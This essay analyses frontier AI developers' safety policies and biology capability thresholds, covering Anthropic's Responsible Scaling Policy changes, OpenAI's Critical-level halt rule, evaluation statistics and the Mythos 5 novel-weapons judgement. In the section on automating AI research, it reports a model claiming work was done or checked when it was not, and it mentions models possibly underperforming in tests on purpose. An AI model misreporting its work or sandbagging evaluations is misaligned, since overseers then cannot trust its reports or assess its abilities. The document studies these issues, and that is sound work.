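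Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with a set of commitments that do depend on competitors. In the July version, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
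- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor merely adopts a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

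"Highly capable" here refers only to a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, such as one that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Neither promise would apply to a model that helped novices make biological weapons but fell short of that threshold, however far ahead Anthropic was. For such a model, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises do not cover, but it no longer promises to pause.

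Anthropic's reason is that the overall risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

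This could well be true of a particular pause, but every developer can make the same argument about every other, and if they all accept it, nobody ever pauses. Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected to face that choice, though it concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

People disagree about how firm the pledge had been. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite, says in his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. A LessWrong commenter on the essay replied that Anthropic employees had told him in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should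 hold the company to it. This is one person's recollection, but it fits what Karnofsky concedes. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

The new policy partly addresses the shifting-baseline objection. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports and promises to say in them when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' systems. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to go ahead, it must also describe how its models and precautions compare with competitors' and what it has done to press for regulation. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the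 report. These rules make it harder for total risk to rise unnoticed, but they don't limit how high it can rise.

The promises to delay are weaker than they look because Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind, or "strong evidence" that all of them are being careful. It admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell. AI companies keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic is likely to be uncertain most of the time, and neither promise applies when it is.

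## Thresholds: where developers draw the line

Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research, so they depend on where the company puts that threshold. Most commitments in these policies work the same way. The developer describes a level of ability, called a capability threshold, and says what it will do when a model reaches it. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic calls this an "if-then" commitment.

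AI capabilities improve gradually. Each model might be slightly better than the last at troubleshooting a failed experiment, and no single improvement turns a harmless model into a dangerous one. But safeguards take time to build and get in the way of legitimate users, so a developer needs to decide in advance when they become necessary. Drink-driving laws solve a similar problem. The risk of a crash rises steadily with each drink, and a driver just under the limit isn't perfectly safe, but the law sets a specific limit so that drivers and police know when the penalty applies.

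### The biology thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds that cover biological weapons. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has two, one for "non-novel" weapons and one for "novel" weapons. Anthropic's model documentation calls these CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it lets them do | What the developer then does |
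|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "create known biological or chemical threats", through "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools of 2021 | Tightens security, and adds safeguards against misuse before external release |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector"; or the model itself, connected to equipment, can make "a regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention | Halts further development until it has specified Critical-level safeguards and security |
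| Anthropic, CB-1 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Keeps or improves its current protections, including classifiers and access controls |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a novel weapon without having to recruit one of a few "world-leading specialists" | Extends protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advises policymakers on the threat |

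Anthropic makes CB-2 more specific in footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programmes. The specialists might number in the hundreds worldwide. The weapon must be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines them as levels at which a model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" if the developer takes no measures against it. When a model reaches one, the company must review a safety case, a detailed argument that the developer has reduced the risks to a manageable level, before any external launch. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels in certain domains to catch less extreme risks sooner. The announcement does not name the domains.

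### How the three would classify the same model

The table below applies the three companies' wording, read literally, to four hypothetical models. For Google DeepMind, it uses the general definition of a critical level.

| Invented model | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a chemistry graduate make enough of a known toxin to kill a dozen people | High | Below CB-1 | Below a critical level |
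| Helps a biology graduate obtain and release an existing pathogen that could kill thousands, but not make one | Below High | CB-1 | At a critical level |
| Runs a robotic laboratory that makes a known, regulated virus with no human help | Critical | CB-1 at most | At a critical level |
| Helps an expert develop a new agent as deadly as anthrax, but not disperse it | Critical | Probably below CB-2 | Depends on whether the expert could manage the rest |

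OpenAI's staff might well rate the first model below High, because the framework as a whole is about severe harm. But the threshold refers only to "known" threats, without specifying their size.

The biggest practical difference is in the case of the robotic laboratory, where OpenAI would have to halt development. Anthropic could continue with the kind of protections it already has, because its CB-2 threshold covers only novel weapons. A statement that a model "did not reach the highest biology threshold" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which developer's threshold was used.

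The CB-1 threshold now barely distinguishes one Anthropic release from another. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's model documentation, lists Claude Mythos Preview as having likely crossed it, and thezvi expects essentially all of the company's future models to need the protections CB-1 calls for. He adds that an open-weight model could presumably never meet the standard Anthropic recommends to the whole industry at this level. That standard requires a strong argument that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which is hard to show when anyone can remove the model's refusals.

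### Amplifying an existing danger or creating a new one

A model reaches the first of OpenAI's two levels, High, if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. It reaches the second, Critical, if it creates a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with "no ready precedent". In biology, the concern at High is more frequent attacks with known agents, while the main concern at Critical is a new agent as deadly and transmissible as the worst known ones.

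OpenAI treats the two differently because societies have some defences against familiar attacks. Doctors may recognise the disease, and there may already be a vaccine. Nobody has prepared for a new biological agent. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards at Critical even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

But a new danger is not always worse than an existing one. A model that made smallpox attacks ten times as frequent would only amplify an existing danger, yet it could kill far more people than a new agent that spreads poorly. OpenAI also departs from the distinction in its own biology threshold, which counts a model as Critical if it makes a known, regulated agent without human help, even though only the way of producing the weapon is new.

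### The rule to halt development

Since April 2025, OpenAI's rule has been to halt further development if a model reaches Critical in any of the three tracked categories, until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is stricter than a rule about release alone, and it addresses the risk that a model can do damage inside the company or be stolen before release.

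The rule's weak point is the word "specified", which read literally means that a written description of the safeguards would be enough to end the halt. OpenAI presumably intends more than that, since elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. But it had not written the Critical standard when it adopted the rule, as Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The company would therefore write the standard for ending its own halt, and might have to do so while development of an expensive model was paused.

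The rule also does not forbid releasing a Critical model. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), Terra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it in October to developers and to all users on several paid plans. OpenAI kept the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra, its first model at that level. One task OpenAI suggests for Terra is reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software.

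### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a risk threshold: the chance that cybercriminals use a model to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points.

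Other industries use such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because people ultimately care about risk. Setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that the risk is acceptable once it has a model it wants to release. It also lets the company adopt better safety measures as they become available, as long as the risk stays below the limit.

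An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of threshold are linked. Suppose a developer requires safeguards once a model would give a group attempting a biological attack at least a 1% chance of success. For simplicity, assume no group could succeed without the model. The expected number of successful attacks a year is then the number of attempts a year, multiplied by the chance of success with the model and the chance that the safeguards fail.

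| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success with the model | Chance that safeguards fail | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the threshold, with safeguards | 50 | 2% | 5% | One in 20 years |
| The same model, fewer attempts | 5 | 2% | 5% | One in 200 years |
| The same model after thieves publish its weights | 50 | 2% | 100% | One a year |
| Under the threshold, no safeguards | 50 | 0.5% | 100% | One in 4 years |

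The first three cases involve the same model and the same threshold, but the risk varies 200-fold. The model in the last row is a quarter as capable as the others, yet it causes five times as many attacks as in the first case because the threshold required no safeguards for it.

A developer can reduce this last problem by acting before a model reaches the threshold. Flynn and colleagues say that Google DeepMind applies some safety measures earlier. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning well before a model reached a threshold. Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024, saying that evaluation science was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be.

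Suppose that society will accept at most one such attack per century. With 50 attempts a year and no safeguards, each attempt could have at most a 0.02% chance of success, so the developer should have set its threshold there instead of at 1%. The 2% model would be acceptable only if its safeguards failed no more than 1% of the time. The right threshold depends on how many attempts the developer expects, how reliable its safeguards need to be, how many people an attack would kill, and how much risk it will accept, but a developer that publishes only a capability threshold does not have to state any of these.

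Real thresholds usually leave out the chance of success too. Stein-Perlman notes that OpenAI's High level for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or enabling all of them, a 10,000-fold difference.

### Why developers use capability thresholds anyway

The best argument for capability thresholds is that a developer can test for them before anyone has been hurt, for example by putting novices in a laboratory and counting how many succeed. By contrast, the number of attempts in the calculation above would be largely a guess, because nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics comparable to the records of a very large number of flights that aviation regulators can use. A tenfold error in that number would produce a tenfold error in the result.

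Koessler and colleagues add that risk thresholds would give companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. A company that wanted to release a model could halve its estimate of the number of attackers, and nobody could show that the new estimate was wrong. Someone would also have to weigh possible deaths against the model's benefits, although a company that sets a capability threshold makes the same trade-off without having to say so.

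They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They compare this to how American nuclear regulators use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate. This seems the right compromise, since even a rough estimate would show whether a capability threshold was too high by a factor of ten or a thousand. However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a numerical risk limit against which readers could check its thresholds.

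### Are the thresholds too vague?

Terms such as "meaningful" assistance and "significantly help" leave a lot of room for judgement. Stein-Perlman also criticises OpenAI's requirement that safeguards at High "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. He points out that this standard would be right for any dangerous capability at any level, so it doesn't specify what would suffice at High.

In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It said that predefined tests could miss new risks or turn out to be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed often. These are good reasons to keep particular tests out of a policy, but they don't justify a vague threshold. OpenAI could say what share of novices would have to succeed and still choose the test later. Anthropic is more specific in its footnotes to CB-2 than OpenAI has been.

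Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows that precision has limits. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. In Anthropic's example, if models would normally advance by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale each year, doubling the rate would mean about an 81-fold increase, because two years of progress would fit into one.

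According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is just short of double, but the interval extends well above and below that, so even a numerical threshold can leave a company free to choose whether to say it has crossed it.

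### Companies set their own thresholds

A company that sets its own threshold has a conflict of interest. In thezvi's view, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made the conflict worse by replacing fixed lists of safeguards for future models with a requirement to make a strong argument for safety. "They decide what is a good argument," he writes, and he expects that a company can convince itself whenever a release matters enough to it.

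Anthropic says in its policy that third parties governing all the relevant developers would probably be best placed to decide which safety arguments are adequate. Koessler and colleagues similarly regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to broader criticism of the company by listing costly decisions it had made, such as filtering biology questions very strictly and delaying Mythos. But these decisions do not commit the company to making similar ones in the future.

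Thresholds shared by several companies would be a better answer, because careful companies would be at less of a disadvantage. On 1 December 2026 the Greek news site InfoCom reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed common standards under which companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards when their models were about to exceed a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

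OpenAI wants to base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also measures general ability, so it could only show which models to examine more closely, like the EU's computing figure.

### Do the thresholds move as models approach them?

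Critics also suspect that companies raise a threshold when a model gets close to it. They can point to a change recorded in Anthropic's changelog. In October 2024, the company turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not need those safeguards.

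In May 2026 Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires that the model could replace a world-leading specialist from start to finish. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it looks more like a higher threshold, because a model could help such a team greatly without replacing the specialist. The new wording may still describe the danger better if the main obstacle for such teams is a shortage of specialists.

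The AI research threshold has changed the most. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the version then in force, but that ruling out a crossing with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. It reworded the threshold in April and again on 8 July, when it said the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was constant or slowing. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might then continue unchanged, whereas the threshold was meant to identify the start of runaway acceleration.

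METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after the July change. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had "already been crossed".

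Later events count against the suspicion. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of current ones. On 9 November, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the pace of the company's research.

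Anthropic's promises to delay depend on a particular model crossing this threshold or being about to. But if the company's pace of research can meet the threshold before any model does, outsiders cannot easily tell when the promises begin to apply.

Revising a threshold can be reasonable. Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, when language models were little more than chat programs, and it was unlikely to have put every threshold in the right place. Some revisions have added thresholds, such as one in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic also publishes marked-up copies of many new versions, so anyone can compare the wording. It could remove much of the remaining suspicion by applying the old threshold to any model already in training when the threshold changes.

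OpenAI will face the same question. Constantin reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework after concluding that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI has since released models at that level, so when it words any new cyber threshold, it will know which side its own products fall on.

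## Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold

However a developer words a threshold, someone has to judge whether a new model has crossed it. Developers cannot test this directly for biological weapons, because nobody can let volunteers try to build one. They rely on indirect evidence instead, and a few people inside the company decide how to interpret it.

### How OpenAI reaches a decision

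Suppose OpenAI wants to know whether a new frontier model has reached the High threshold for biology. Staff first run automated tests, which OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls scalable evaluations. Each test measures a proxy for the dangerous ability, meaning something that is easier to test and ought to rise and fall with it. For instance, answering questions about a failed laboratory procedure is a proxy for helping someone fix one.

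For each test, OpenAI sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. A lower indicative threshold catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones. OpenAI says it wants few errors of either kind, but it does not give the scores in the framework, so outsiders can't tell which kind it tries harder to avoid.

OpenAI staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses, on its highest settings and with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. If OpenAI planned to publish the weights, staff might also fine-tune the model, since an attacker could do the same.

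The scores go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the report. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive might be a laboratory study, a consultation with biologists, an assessment by an outside organisation, or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model.

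The group doesn't have to follow the scores, and it also weighs other evidence, such as how reliable each test is. But if every score is below its cut-off, the group may end its review there. The only required checks for anything the automated tests missed are then the periodic deep dives that OpenAI uses to validate them.

The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasoning, though it may redact or summarise them.

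By November 2026, OpenAI also required a safety review each time a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to external release. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear which ones are.

Anthropic follows a similar procedure, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two versions of one model that it released in June. Specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.

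### Why failing a test proves so little

A model that takes over a well-defended test network even once has the ability to do so. A failed attempt may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers chose poor prompts, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. To show that a model lacks an ability, testers would have to rule out every method that someone might later try.

The number of attempts matters even when the method is right. If a model fails a task in all 30 attempts, evaluators can rule out only success rates above roughly 10% by the usual 95% standard. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 30 attempts about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

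A much lower success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. At 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 30 test attempts all fail | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 39% |
| 5% | 21% | 92% |
| 10% | 4% | 99% |

A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of failing every attempt in a 30-attempt test and looking incapable, but an attacker who used it for 50 attempts would very probably succeed at least once.

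This assumes the attempts are independent and the attacker can tell when one has worked. Both assumptions are fairly realistic for software, where a model can often try an exploit in minutes and see immediately whether it got in. In biology, an attempt may take weeks of laboratory work, and repeated attempts may all fail for the same reason.

Average scores can also hide occasional successes. In one test, Mythos 5 had to design RNA sequences that would score highly on an unknown laboratory measurement. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had already given the task to 57 people with strong backgrounds in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5's average result beat the 75th percentile of this group but not the best person, whom it beat in one of its eight runs. If one in eight is its true rate, ten more runs would have about a 74% chance of producing at least one such design, but someone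 would have to make and measure the designs to identify it.

### What proxy tests can and can't settle

Proxy tests are best at showing that a weak model is below a threshold. A model that can't answer basic virology questions is unlikely to guide anyone through difficult laboratory work. A high score is less conclusive because it shows only that the model can provide one of several things an attacker would need. For example, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a set of virology questions with images, while experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic can no longer use that test to argue that the model can't help someone make a weapon, although the score doesn't prove that it can.

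Scores can also fall for reasons that have little to do with ability. On one of two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just under Anthropic's benchmark of 0.80, although the older Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic found that the newer model gave shorter answers and often left out small steps that earned points. It did not treat the lower score as a loss of ability, which seems right, but a developer could use similar reasoning to dismiss a high score.

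Anthropic had better evidence for its threshold on automating AI research than any developer can collect about biological weapons, because it could watch the model do the actual work. It examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 by its staff. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. In one case, it told an engineer that a software release looked healthy after checking for only one type of error. Anthropic used Claude to find these problems, so the counts are approximate, but they support its conclusion in June that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers.

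### Why elicitation gives a lower bound

OpenAI regards any one-time attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what people could get it to do. Testers try a limited set of prompts, tools and kinds of further training, so others may be able to get the model to do much more. After release, many more people experiment with the model and better tools appear, so it can become more dangerous in practice without any change to its weights.

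The RNA test shows how this can happen. In a second version, Anthropic gave the models the reports and scores from eight earlier attempts by Mythos Preview and raised the time limit from two hours to 24. Mythos 5 improved on every measure except its predictions across the full set of sequences, so anyone who had seen only the two-hour results would have underestimated it.

Ordinary mistakes can also distort the results. While testing Mythos 5, Anthropic discovered that tool errors had affected its published scores for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. The corrections were very minor, but Anthropic hadn't known about the errors when it assessed that model. A model may also underperform in tests, deliberately or not. So if a model scores just below a threshold, its true ability could easily be above it.

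### Precautionary classification

Developers have sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because their tests could not show that it was under the threshold. This is called precautionary classification.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the safeguards for ASL-3, the third of the safety levels it then used, because it could not rule out that the model gave enough help with biological weapons to require them. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports a wide range of biological tests, including trials of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons, expert red-teaming and automated virology tasks.

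Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High for biology and chemistry. In April, when it published its framework, OpenAI had said that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology. In the agent's system card, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach. It gave a similar reason in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became its first release treated as High for cybersecurity.

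| Model | Evidence | Stated reason | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Acquisition trials, red-teaming and automated tests left the question open | Anthropic could not rule out the level of help that required ASL-3 | Classifiers that block dangerous chemical and biological requests; stronger security against theft of the weights |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | No definitive evidence of meaningful help to a novice | Precaution | Training to refuse, constant monitoring of biology requests, action against accounts that misuse the model |
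| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | No definitive evidence that it could automate cyberattacks from start to finish | OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the threshold | Safety training, automated monitoring, vetted access to advanced cyber abilities |

In all three cases the developer still released the model, with more safeguards than it would otherwise have needed. The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex relied more on vetting users, which makes sense for an ability that defenders need as much as attackers do.

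Precaution can be reasonable even when a model is probably under the threshold, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that releasing a model without safeguards would cause $10 billion of expected harm if it is over the threshold and none if it is under. Safeguards would prevent nine-tenths of that harm and cost $90 million in staff time, lost sales and annoyed users. They are worth adding if the chance that the model is over the threshold is more than 1% ($90 million divided by $9 billion). If the only alternative to release without safeguards were to halt development, which would cost $5 billion and prevent all the harm, the chance would have to be more than 50%.

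Precautionary classification has been more common at the lower threshold in each area, perhaps partly because OpenAI can add safeguards to a High model and still sell it, whereas its framework calls for a halt at Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, but it designated the model Critical only after gathering more evidence.

A drawback of precaution is that outsiders can't tell whether a model that a company "treats as" High is far above the threshold, just above it or below it. Anthropic says it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards needed to keep the risk low are already in place. This is a sensible use of staff time, but the public learns less about how quickly the capability is growing. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that Anthropic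 has little reason to keep checking new models against the CB-1 threshold for known weapons, except for Haiku models, its smallest.

### Mythos 5 and novel biological weapons

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but also said that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true because a model crosses CB-2 only if it can take the place of a world-leading specialist.

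Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant diseases and three general microbiologists, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to use Mythos 5 to design a way of protecting crops from an imaginary engineered strain of rice blast, a fungal disease. Independent experts judged that two of the three generalist pairs produced better and more feasible plans than every specialist pair. They also estimated that plans like these would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

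Six pairs is a very small sample. If the ranking were pure chance, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five. The result doesn't show that generalists with Mythos 5 are better than specialists with it, but it would be surprising if specialists still had a large advantage. A more serious problem is that no pairs worked without the model. Specialists might have had little advantage on this task even without Mythos 5, in which case there was little difference for the model to reduce.

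In another test, Mythos 5 had to predict which of 1,000 altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. It did better than Anthropic's earlier models, and it stayed accurate when given potentially misleading training data, which made the earlier models less accurate. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement. Several experts in the red-teaming exercises also reported that the model did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

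Anthropic gave these main reasons for judging that the model was still below CB-2:

- It was good at combining and extending published knowledge, but rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to make its designs too complicated.
- It had poor strategic judgement. It carried out plans in which it had already detected flaws, and reviewers repeatedly had to make it revise or withdraw overoptimistic proposals.
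- Anthropic could not test the model's designs in a laboratory, so it didn't know whether they would work.
- AI systems tend to do worse in real work than in well-defined tests, and getting the best scientific results from them still takes a lot of expertise in both the science and language models.

In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and all five plans had critical gaps.

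The argument that the model's ideas are weak is the most convincing, since people turn to a world-leading specialist largely for solutions they can't find in the literature. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 may already be able to replace such experts in a few areas, but the CB-2 threshold covers a whole project, from design to deployment.

The argument that users need expertise is much weaker. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which could hire biologists and skilled users of language models, as Anthropic did for its exercise. Anthropic also expects that better tools and prompts could fix some of the model's faults, such as inventing citations and losing track of requirements in long sessions.

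The lack of laboratory tests doesn't support either conclusion, so the judgment depends on what the company does when it is uncertain. With Opus 4, Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards. It still takes this approach to CB-1, and says it would place Mythos 5 there unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. For CB-2, it seems to have reversed the burden of proof.

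Anthropic's rewording of the threshold in May also mattered a great deal. The earlier threshold, as ConductAtlas recorded, was about helping moderately resourced teams. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams' work on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. Moderately resourced teams would presumably get some of the same help, so it would have been hard to argue that the model was below the earlier threshold.

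### The safeguards Anthropic added anyway

Anthropic's decision on CB-2 mattered less in practice than it might have, because the company had already decided that Fable 5 would pass requests about advanced biological research to an older model. Anthropic also planned to give vetted users access to the full biological abilities of Mythos 5 for specific beneficial purposes.

The new classifiers flagged a lot of harmless work. Anthropic said at the launch that it had put broad coverage first to release Fable 5 sooner, and would make the classifiers more precise later. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) called the range of biology questions that triggered the switch "(sometimes comically) broad". Biologists bore much of the burden of Anthropic's uncertainty for two months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the number of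 blocks by about 85% that August, but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

The classifiers also can't protect against theft. Anthropic conceded that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority, and it kept its existing ASL-3 security controls. It rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low but higher than for any of its previous models, with significant uncertainty.

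### Are these judgements just impressions?

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic's method more generally. It reviews the next version of the model, released in September, but Anthropic used a similar mix of evidence for both versions. According to the review, the CB-2 evaluations have drifted from formal tests to "what are largely vibe checks", because models keep getting top scores on the formal tests and the remaining tests don't seem very precise.

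The criticism is partly fair. Anthropic set numerical benchmarks for its automated tests of Mythos 5, but said that meeting them was necessary, not sufficient, to show a dangerous ability. Every Anthropic model since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had beaten the reference score on the gene-therapy virus task. Anthropic therefore had to rely on expert opinion, and it gave no benchmark for the plant-biology exercise, which it considered the strongest single piece of evidence. It could have said beforehand how well the generalists would have to do for the result to count as crossing the threshold.

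Still, the exercises were more rigorous than the phrase "vibe checks" suggests. They had independent graders, and the chemistry trial included a comparison group with only internet access. Expert judgement can also catch faults that an automated test would miss, such as a model's tendency to go ahead with a plan it has identified as flawed. Anthropic published enough evidence against its own conclusion for readers to reach a different one.

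Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less emphasis on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on assessing the overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. This better reflects how uncertain the evidence is, but an overall assessment is harder for outsiders to check than whether a model crossed a stated threshold.

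### The September 2026 finding on Opus 5.5

On 1 September Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2. Three weeks later it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, a model for general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives two reasons. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the chemical and biological tests, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that, in Anthropic's view, kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

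Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside organisations that tested the model before release. Frontier Design had also taken part in the plant-biology exercise with Mythos 5.

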